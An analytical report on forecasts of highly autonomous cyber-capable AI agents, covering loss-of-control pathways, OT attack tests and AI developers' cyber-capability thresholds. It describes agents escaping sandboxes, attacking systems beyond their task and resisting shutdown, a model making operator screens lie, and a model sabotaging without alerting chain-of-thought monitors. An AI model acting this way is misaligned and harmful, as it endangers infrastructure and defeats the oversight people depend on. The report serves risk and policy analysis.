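The two threat models can also merge, since someone who releases a self-copying agent may be unable to regain control of it. Most criminals have a reason to avoid losing control, because they can't sell access or collect ransoms through a worm that no longer responds to them, but an operator who wants only to cause damage does not.

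## Warnings about state-run autonomous cyber agents

Governments sometimes want only to cause damage, and they have far more money and patience than criminals. In spring 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, in which Ee, Rosen and colleagues forecast agents that could run a hacking campaign for months without supervision. Dubber and Lazar had gone further in 2025, arguing that military agents of this kind could escape their makers' control and do catastrophic damage to power, fuel and water supplies. Neither paper describes an existing system.

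### What would count as a HACCA

Ee and colleagues describe a hypothetical system they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). It would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks from beginning to end, and stay hidden afterwards. It would also sustain a long campaign by setting up the computers it runs on, coordinating its copies, obtaining money and processors, avoiding shutdown and adapting to what defenders do. A state's staff could do some of this work, but each contact with the agent is a clue to who sent it, so even a state that could supervise its agent has a reason to let it run unsupervised.

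The definition of a HACCA doesn't limit its goal, which could be as narrow as copying one ministry's email for a year or as broad as weakening a country's economy. Even the narrow goal would involve many decisions that a narrow exploitation agent leaves to its operator, such as when to stay inactive to avoid detection.

Ee and colleagues specify how skilled a HACCA must be using a scale of "operational capability" from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale ranks attackers by what they can spend on one operation.

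| Level | Typical attacker | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur, over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist, over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a state such as Iran or North Korea | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the United States, China or Russia | 1,000 | $1 billion |

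A HACCA must at least match OC3, which is described as the level of ten experienced hackers working for several months. The threshold is OC3 because attackers at that level can sustain a campaign against a well-defended target. The Colonial Pipeline attack is one cited example. An agent at that level could also do things that governments care about, such as spying on an important target or preparing to disable infrastructure in a later conflict.

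The OC scale measures the resources that go into an attack, and AI changes how much those resources cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, which an amateur could easily afford. GTG-1002, with people directing it, seems to have done the work of about ten hackers. So OC3 describes what a human team can achieve better than it predicts what an equivalent agent would cost.

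### Checking the 2028 to 2030 estimate

Ee and colleagues suggest that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assume a HACCA would have to succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a human expert a month, or about 192 working hours. They then count how many times the best models' task length must double to reach a month.

The software engineering estimate starts from GPT-5.2, which managed tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings. The hacking estimate starts from AISI's figure of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, which leaves 7.2 doublings. Both use doubling times estimated in 2025, seven months for software and eight for hacking. The table repeats the calculation with AISI's newer rates.

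| Skill | Doublings needed | Original doubling time and date | Newer doubling time and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4.9 | 7 months: late 2028 | 4.2 months: autumn 2027 |
| Hacking | 7.2 | 8 months: spring 2030 | 4.7 months: spring 2028 |

A HACCA needs both skills, so the later of the two dates matters more, and it is now two years earlier. The newer rates are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while the starting points use 50%. This probably makes little difference, because AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both levels. A separate check gives a similar date. If Claude Mythos Preview's horizon in spring 2026 was eight hours at 80% reliability, about the longest AISI's tasks could measure, and horizons double every 4.7 months, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2028.

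The real date could be later for several reasons. A HACCA may need to handle tasks longer than a month, and if it needed to handle six-month tasks, the newer hacking rate would add about a year. Some steps of an attack also allow only one try, so the agent must be reliable, and GPT-5.2's software horizon drops from over six hours to 55 minutes when 80% reliability is required. But an attacker can often retry cheaply, and Ee and colleagues note that falling costs could make an unreliable agent dangerous sooner than its success rate suggests.

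The largest gap in these trends is that they don't measure whether an agent can hide for months from people looking for it or pay for its own computers. How soon such agents arrive will depend on the necessary skill that develops most slowly, as Ee and colleagues acknowledge. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that solving Zero Energy does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

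Progress on the attack itself has nevertheless been fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that fully autonomous attacks remained limited. According to TechInformed, it described agents that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Ten months later, two models finished that range without help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The 2030 forecast for hacking skill now looks too late. There is much less evidence about when the rest of what a HACCA needs will be available.

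Ee and colleagues think the first HACCAs would cost tens of millions of dollars, which might limit them to the United States and China. Running one might take tens to hundreds of H100 processors. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of two million household devices would provide the computing power of about 40 H100s at most, which is at the low end of that range. In Ee and colleagues' illustrative timetable, Russia, Iran and North Korea might have HACCAs within one to three years, and skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars might have them within three to seven.

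### From a tool to a threat actor

Ee and colleagues first consider HACCAs as tools. Spying on a foreign network occupies skilled staff for months or years, so an intelligence service can maintain only a limited number of footholds and hesitates to lose one by launching an attack the victim will notice. An agent that maintained the access itself would reduce the staff time each foothold needs. A government could hold more footholds and would worry less about losing one, so it might attack more often.

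Some governments are already interested in using such agents. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the American cyber strategy of March 2026 includes a promise to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption". Just Security later reported on a government memo that suggests private companies may run cyber operations for Washington, and found nothing in it that excludes AI agents. The writer works at the institute that published the HACCA forecast, so has some stake in this reading. Ee and colleagues worry that private contractors may have the weakest oversight. They mention APT41, a Chinese group that works for the state and has also attacked video game companies with ransomware for its members' own profit.

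A HACCA could also become a threat actor in its own right if its operators permanently lost the ability to direct, change or shut it down. Ee and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

| Pathway | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent departs from its operator's goal, through a design flaw or behaviour of its own | An agent sent to disrupt a military network spreads and shuts down hospitals |
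| Adversarial exploitation | An enemy manipulates the agent's inputs, messages or memory | A hostile state takes over the command channel and turns the agent on its owner |
| Multi-agent failures | Many agents interact in ways nobody predicted | Several agents attack overlapping networks and cause outages in allied countries |

The misalignment pathway has the most evidence. OpenAI's agents turned a test into an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, months after the forecast appeared. For adversarial exploitation, Ee and colleagues rely mainly on laboratory work with jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. Their example is also a slightly odd fit, because an agent captured by a hostile state has a new operator and becomes an independent threat actor only if the sabotage leaves nobody in charge. Their precedent for multi-agent failures is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs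 drove American share prices down within minutes. A smaller example, closer to hacking, occurred on the message board in July, when one agent took another's "GO" as permission to continue.

They also include a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which American intelligence officers test a HACCA in a sandbox and give it a copy of its own weights so it can practise making backups. It escapes through an unknown flaw, and an engineer notices only hours later. Months later, an unidentified attacker starts breaking into cloud companies around the world, using methods the officers recognise. OpenAI's agents escaped a test in a similar way, but without a copy of their model.

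Staying rogue would also be harder than going rogue. An escaped HACCA would have to pay for its own computing, keep a stable aim while its memory and circumstances changed, and survive its maker's attempts to get it back. Outsiders or makers have disabled earlier malware, such as WannaCry and the Mozi botnet, with kill switches. Ee and colleagues think early HACCAs would probably fail at some of these tasks. Later ones might survive as "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that police and companies keep in check but never eliminate.

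They see two main ways that balance could fail. An escaped agent might find a way to improve itself with far fewer resources, or a weak government might shelter it in return for money, as militias in Myanmar protect online scam centres. They rightly call the diplomatic scenarios highly speculative, since an agent would need to be good at negotiating as well as hacking.

### Why states would aim agents at infrastructure

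Dubber and Lazar, at the Australian National University, call their version a military AI cyber agent, or MAICA. They think two groups of researchers have missed the danger. Those who study the loss of control over AI have focused on a future superintelligence and said little about how it would do its damage, while those who study military AI have focused on robots that kill, which usually can't do much after they run out of fuel.

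They expect a military agent's main target to be infrastructure, because a state can coerce another country by threatening to cut off its electricity, fuel or water. In their example, a government orders an agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent finds the electoral commission, breaks in and learns from its internal documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before polling day. It wipes the records and their backups eight days before the vote. The agent works out this timing itself. Nobody has publicly shown a real agent making this kind of judgement about harm for a state.

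States may also want what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand". In nuclear strategy, a dead hand is a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy has killed the country's leaders or cut off contact with them. A cyber version would attack the enemy's infrastructure without an order. It might appeal most to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar conclude that governments will race to deploy such agents before testing them properly, which makes an accident more likely.

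Past incidents only partly support the claim about infrastructure. In one dataset that Ee and colleagues cite, about 60% of publicly attributed state-sponsored incidents were espionage, 28% were disruptions and 11% were more serious attacks that degraded a system. Russia launched an unprecedented number of cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine, but its conventional weapons did vastly more damage. GTG-1002 also had some success at espionage, so a state seems more likely to use its first HACCA for espionage than for sabotage, though it could later use the access gained for sabotage.

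Coercion is also difficult because a threat works only if the enemy believes it, but a state that proves it can switch off a power grid also shows the enemy what to repair. Ee and colleagues think HACCAs would not solve this problem. Dubber and Lazar rely on the same fact when they argue that inspectors could not verify a ban because disclosing an exploit destroys its value. The problem also applies to a dead hand, which cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it and may look like a bluff if a government merely announces it.

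Their other main argument is that software needs no supplies and can copy itself. An armed drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they compare a single rogue drone to an industrial accident. They imagine an agent that spreads pieces of its model across many machines, with spare copies of each piece. The network would repair itself when defenders removed some pieces, and defenders could never be sure they had found them all.

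Software has its own supply problem because it needs computing power, and the experiments on self-copying showed that a model runs slowly when it is split across cheap devices. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge the delays and bandwidth demands but regard them as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They may be right, but every shard of the model still has to run on a machine that somebody owns and pays for, and Ee and colleagues see this physical footprint as a weakness that defenders can use.

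### From entering a network to damaging equipment

Engineers call systems such as the water company's pump network operational technology, or OT. OT is often poorly separated from the office network. In a 2024 survey that Ee and colleagues cite, only 16% of organisations had fully isolated their OT or safety systems.

An attacker inside the OT network can stop equipment more easily than break it. Wiping the programs from the controllers could halt a plant for weeks, because engineers often have to restore them one at a time. Breaking equipment is much harder, partly because many plants have mechanical protection, such as pressure relief valves, that network commands cannot override. Attackers who used the TRITON malware against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia accidentally triggered its emergency shutdown twice, which led to their discovery. Stuxnet's makers reportedly bought sample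 equipment to practise on, which would be hard for an agent that exists only as software. Even with that practice, Stuxnet destroyed only about 1,000 of several thousand centrifuges and delayed Iran's programme without ending it.

Ships and aircraft are more exposed because they have no safe state while they are moving. Ee and colleagues point to the cargo ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, at a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion. That was an accident, but an attack could cause the same failure. Attacks that do no physical damage could cost even more. Lloyd's, the insurance market, has modelled an attack on payment systems that would cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years.

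Early tests gave little evidence of whether agents could handle industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 got stuck on the office systems of AISI's Cooling Tower range, just as the first Mythos Preview had. The best public evidence comes from a study that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026. The study used an isolated laboratory in Virginia with real controllers, a motor, a robotic arm and the software operators use to monitor a plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), models achieved all eight attack objectives. They started with only the network's boundaries and had no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. In one run, a model went from breaking in to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took administrator control of the arm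 and moved it.

The most worrying test targeted the operators' software. A model first changed the wrong version of the display. When that had no effect, it found the version the control room was using and took over its screens. It also found that one gateway already had open connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. It wrote that it could send commands to the equipment while also making "the operator screens lie". Staff who trust a false screen would be slow to switch the pumps to manual operation, so the water company would lose one of its better protections.

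Firewalls and separation between networks slowed the models, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting kept a motor from starting remotely. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, which a skilled engineer could also have done, though more slowly. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the findings as preliminary and says the models needed human approval before each exploit and before any physical action. Help Net Security mentions only the approval for physical actions. In both accounts a person controlled the last step, and moving an arm in a controlled way does not show that the models could wreck a machine. Booz Allen, which sells security services, did not name the two models.

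Another security company, Frenos, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three commercial models produced workable plans 89.5% to 92.9% of the time. The best openly available model did so 36.2% of the time. Frenos supplied the information about each target, and some of the plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The 90% figure therefore measures how often models wrote competent plans, and is little evidence of whether an agent could choose a target or carry out the plan.

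No AI agent is publicly known to have caused physical damage in a real attack. The closest case was in Mexico, where an intruder used Claude and other commercial AI to map government networks in January 2026. The AI singled out a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to its control systems. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

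In the six months before October 2026, other attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, although AI involvement could have gone unnoticed. The attacks show that physical disruption does not always require as much preparation as Stuxnet did.

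### How an agent could set off a nuclear crisis

Nuclear-armed states have said they want to keep AI away from the decision to launch, and Dubber and Lazar think the danger of involving it is well understood. Ee and colleagues describe another danger, which could arise even if no AI had any authority over nuclear weapons. It comes from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Some NC3 satellites and networks also serve ordinary military operations.

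During a crisis, one state might send an agent to disrupt another's conventional forces. The agent could reach a network that also supports nuclear forces, either because it spread further than intended or because its operators didn't know the network was shared. The other state would see its warning system failing and be unable to tell an accident from the start of a nuclear strike. It might have little time to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. A Russian missile, for example, takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States.

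HACCAs would make this more likely in two ways, according to Ee and colleagues. They would make attacks on military systems cheaper and therefore more frequent, which creates more chances to hit the wrong system. Commanders might also be too confident that they know what an agent will do after release. States with poor intelligence about their enemy's nuclear systems are the most likely to hit one by mistake. A criminal's agent or a rogue one could also hit one, and the victim might blame a rival government.

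They consider attacks on banks, hospitals or power stations less likely to lead to nuclear war, because governments would have time to talk. NotPetya supports this view, since no state treated it as a cause for war despite the damage it did. It was a Russian weapon, but its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft.

American commanders have called the current cyber threat to their nuclear systems "fairly minimal", mainly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. Modernisation will connect more of it. Past weaknesses include one in the 1990s that might have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines. Ee and colleagues don't estimate the probability of a crisis, which would require an agent in the wrong system at a bad moment and a misreading by the other side. That combination seems unlikely in any single operation, but it becomes more likely as the number of operations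 grows, and that number could rise a great deal.

### Speculative steps and the wish to keep control

The easiest objection to both papers is that their worst outcomes depend on many things happening. For Dubber and Lazar's catastrophe, a state has to build the agent, deploy it without enough testing and lose control of it. Then the agent has to survive on other people's machines and keep attacking infrastructure. If each of these five steps had an even chance, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. The steps aren't independent, though, and several states might try more than once. Dubber and Lazar criticise other researchers for piling up conditional probabilities, but they do some of this themselves.

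They answer part of this objection by arguing that each piece already exists or is close. To critics who say agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, they reply that cyberspace is easier to understand than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries labels describing its contents. WannaCry and NotPetya had no intelligence and still did more than $14 billion of damage. The reply is good for agents that only need to spread and cause damage. It is weaker for agents pursuing a military aim, since an agent can't learn from traffic labels which hospital shares a power supply with the base it is meant to attack. The recoveries in the Booz Allen test support their reply more than any evidence available in 2025.

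Dubber and Lazar also suggest that defenders might not notice models this large moving across networks. They list several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a company without anyone noticing in time. They say an agent could also put its full model only on machines with spare capacity and leave tiny programs elsewhere. It would still have to hide its processor use on the machines running the full model.

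Ee and colleagues separate what they expect from what is more speculative. They expect states and criminals to use HACCAs as tools, and they treat sustained loss of control as a possible surprise that early systems probably won't cause. They still want preparation, because agents that can support themselves might soon be followed by agents that nobody can shut down. This seems the more defensible of the two positions.

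The other serious objection is that governments want to keep control of their weapons. States rarely do as much damage as they could, because they fear retaliation and harm to their own interests. Ee and colleagues accept this and expect it to restrain governments that use HACCAs. But governments can lose control even of weapons they have tried to limit. Stuxnet spread further than its makers planned, although they had given it an expiry date. Governments also have reasons to accept less control. Close supervision makes an operation easier to trace, a rival's progress makes delay look dangerous, and in a crisis a commander might accept an unpredictable agent because nothing else would work in time.

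Those who warn about these agents want governments to require senior approval and a written risk assessment for the most dangerous operations, and to put kill switches in the agents. But an enemy who finds a kill switch can use it, so a state might prefer an agent without one, especially for a mission deep inside a hostile network.

Dubber and Lazar don't expect a treaty to solve the problem. Cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and they leak. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from America's National Security Agency, and criminals and other governments soon used them. A ban would also do little to stop the states and gangs most willing to take risks. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend preventing the spread of such agents, developing ways to disable them and keeping manual controls in power stations and waterworks.

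A government's wish to keep control is least likely to stop it from building a dead hand, because such a system is meant to act when nobody is left to give it orders. A false alarm could start the system while people who could give it orders were still alive.

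## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

The agents these papers describe would need very capable models, and a few companies make the strongest ones. Several of these companies have published rules for deciding when a model's hacking ability is dangerous enough to need special handling. OpenAI's rules cover capabilities close to those of both the narrow exploitation agent and the broad-goal agent, and the company has already classified models under them.

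### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in losses, far below the economic threshold. The framework sets two capability levels for cybersecurity. Each level lists two abilities, and a model reaches that level if it has either one.

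| Level | Exploiting flaws | Running whole operations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Automates attacks from beginning to end against reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human help | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

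A hardened target is one whose owner has closed the usual ways in. A narrow exploitation agent only exploits flaws. The Critical ability to run operations is closer to what a broad-goal agent needs, because the model has to turn a goal into a plan. The match is inexact because the framework doesn't define how general a "high level desired goal" must be. Crippling a water company would surely count, but obtaining one administrator's password might count too.

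OpenAI treats a model that can only write exploits as no less dangerous than one that can plan a campaign, because either ability is enough to meet its definition. OpenAI reasons that exploits for all software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. That assumes the attacker can also carry out the later stages of the attack, which many criminals could not.

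A High model needs safeguards against misuse before its release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which the framework doesn't define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls even the standard for High "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

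OpenAI's December 2025 description of High also differs from the framework's. There, a model counts as High if it can write zero-day exploits that work remotely on well-protected targets, or if it can "meaningfully assist" a complicated intrusion that is hard to detect. The exploit criterion sounds stricter than the framework, which doesn't mention zero-days at that level, but the intrusion criterion sounds looser, because a model that merely helps a human intruder would qualify. A model could therefore be High under one description and not the other.

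### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without having found that the model had crossed the threshold.

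On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical abilities Astra had. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI said that Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without a person directing each step, which closely follows the zero-day wording. Most of OpenAI's evidence is also about exploits.

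The most relevant evidence comes from two long experiments in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents. In the first experiment, it produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Asked to adapt the attack to the official release, Astra succeeded in another 12 hours. In the second, it took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account.

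OpenAI's benchmarks are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it had found itself.

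The Critical threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's long experiments covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested more widely and found zero-days in phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra meets the threshold therefore depends on what "hardened" means. OpenAI's reading seems reasonable, since a browser that hundreds of millions of people use is well defended by any ordinary standard. A stricter reader could have put Astra just below the threshold, and the framework does not settle the disagreement.

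There was less evidence that Astra could run whole operations. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, it solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded on 59% of attempts. It averaged 52% on tasks about evading detection, compared with 100% on exploitation and network attacks. AISI's result on Zero Energy, where Astra needed only an objective and no hints, fits the wording about operations better than anything OpenAI published in September, but it came three months later.

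In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it built specifically to find and exploit flaws. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This strongly supports the "all severity levels" criterion, but "helped" doesn't make clear how much of the work people did. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, attributes the rating entirely to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without a person.

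### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

OpenAI restricted Astra before and after its release. Inside the company, it encrypted copies of the model, paused work that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read the model's internal activity and automated investigators that examine anything suspicious. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

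Ordinary customers got a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI at first limited those abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a vetting programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch attempts the model doesn't refuse. GPT-6 Cyber went only to selected customers authorised to do work such as penetration testing.

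These steps fit the framework's requirement for safeguards during development, but it is less clear that they fit its requirement to halt. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller work on Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until 1 September. It declared Astra's safeguards sufficient the same day, so the rule itself never forced a halt.

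The September post explains that safeguards at this level must prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. This is arguably the specification the framework asked for, but it sets no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept Astra from release.

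The framework seems not to have changed. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the document, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite already in progress. Astra's system card in September still used the 2025 definitions word for word, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October, but that document covers how models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains, and contains no capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release.

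### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Other developers define dangerous cyber capability differently. The comparison below uses the documents they published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison is a better guide to the available approaches than to what each company would do with a new model today.

| Developer | What its 2025 text measures | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
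| OpenAI | Skill at exploitation, or at whole operations | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Added harm from the model's help | One level, for help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Whether the model makes particular disasters possible | Critical if the model uniquely enables one, High if it helps significantly |
| Anthropic | No fixed measure | None, though the company commits to investigating cyber operations |

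Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines dangerous cyber capability by what an attacker could do with a model's help. Its main strength is that it isn't tied to any one kind of attack. But expected harm is much harder to measure than exploits, because someone has to guess who would use the model, how often they would succeed and what they would have done without it. The first version, from 2024, also had a level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, which describes exploit_agent quite well.

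Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from disasters and identifies the abilities they require. One disaster is the automated end-to-end takeover of a well-protected company network, and another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. These correspond roughly to OpenAI's two abilities, and Meta adds a third disaster, widespread economic damage from scams run at scale. The Critical level covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a disaster, so a model can escape that level if other tools already make the same disaster possible. Successive developers could each release a slightly better model and argue that it added little to the one before.

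Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not for hacking. The company still tested its models' hacking ability, and it banned the accounts behind GTG-1002. Without a threshold, no test result automatically leads to a restriction, and managers decide case by case. This avoids setting a threshold at the wrong level, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to say that the company broke its own rules.

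### Modest skill on a large scale

The PaperCut attacker exploited flaws that the software's maker had already disclosed, in servers that organisations had left exposed. A model could run that campaign without zero-days, novel strategies or hardened targets, so it could break into any number of organisations without showing either of the abilities OpenAI classes as Critical. OpenAI's High level fits this case better because it covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI's rule for choosing which dangers to track also allows a familiar harm to count as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale or at lower cost.

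These levels apply to a model, but the operator chooses the scale of an attack. Whether an agent tries one server or 100,000 depends on the operator's budget and how many copies run at once. A model that gets into 1% of its targets looks harmless on a benchmark, but it would compromise about 1,000 of 100,000 targets. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing with the best available scaffolds and treating its results as a lower bound. Neither step measures the combined effect of many cheap, low-skill attacks.

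Hundreds of intrusions, each costing a company a few million dollars, would also together fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although they might still do more damage than any ransomware gang has so far. OpenAI states that its wider safety work covers smaller harms. Its framework is meant for catastrophes, so this gap would matter only if people took "below Critical" to mean safe.

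### Ability without permission

None of these cyber thresholds measures whether a model would attack someone unasked. Two models equally skilled at exploitation would get the same rating even if one stayed within its task and the other broke out whenever the task was hard. In an OpenAI simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra, which is rated Critical, did so in none. In a different scenario, AISI found that Astra behaved worse than Sol.

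OpenAI deals with the problem through safeguards. Its framework covers separately how a malicious user and a misaligned model could each cause the harm. This division is sensible because refusing a criminal's request does not stop an agent that acts on its own. The July attack broadly matched a risk already described in the framework's entry for High, which states that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring, and to act for long periods without human direction, could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

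That warning did not prevent the attack, partly because of where OpenAI applied the safeguards. The framework requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and a benchmark run does not clearly count as one. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which left out the test behind the attack.

The monitoring that OpenAI has since added also has a weakness. It relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, and the Astra system card reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions in these tests. A malicious operator would give such instructions too, but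 most would first have to get past the model's refusals.

### Endurance and the lack of a common rule

Neither of OpenAI's Critical abilities requires an agent to stay hidden for months, pay for its own computing or copy itself to new machines, the abilities that distinguish a HACCA. OpenAI places the HACCA abilities in what it calls research categories, which have no levels. One, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model that could carry out a long series of actions amounting to a cyberattack without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. Another covers surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown, whether on instructions or on the model's own initiative. OpenAI says it would give replication full thresholds if it found a model capable of causing severe harm that way. For Long-range Autonomy, it promises only a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is already High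 or Critical in another area.

OpenAI set no thresholds for these categories because it considered the threat models too immature to test rigorously. That was a fair judgement in April 2025, before the Palisade experiments and the July attack, but it is harder to defend now. A revised framework would be the obvious place to change it.

Even a well-drawn threshold binds only the company that adopts it. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the same level without comparable protection, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. If Haigh is right that a model comparable to Astra will be available without filters during 2027, OpenAI may have to decide how much its restrictions still achieve, since attackers could download that model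 instead of using OpenAI's.

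## Estimating the risk of each design and where it can be stopped

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a single model can do. The harm that follows also depends on how many people attack with such models, how often they try and what each victim loses. Risk analysts usually combine these factors in one formula:

*expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

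Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of the harm from every possible outcome over the year. It is a good guide to what a narrow exploitation agent will do, but a misleading one for an agent with a broad malicious goal.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a criminal uses a narrow exploitation agent to attack 10,000 websites. Each attempt costs $2 in model use, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The criminal spends $20,000 and causes $500,000 of harm.

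Suppose also that several groups release a total of 20 broad-goal agents in a year, each told to do as much economic damage as possible. Each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, roughly the damage NotPetya did, and otherwise causes none. The expected harm from all 20 is $200 million.

| Invented figures | Narrow exploitation agent | Broad-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 20 |
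| Chance of success | 1% | 0.1% |
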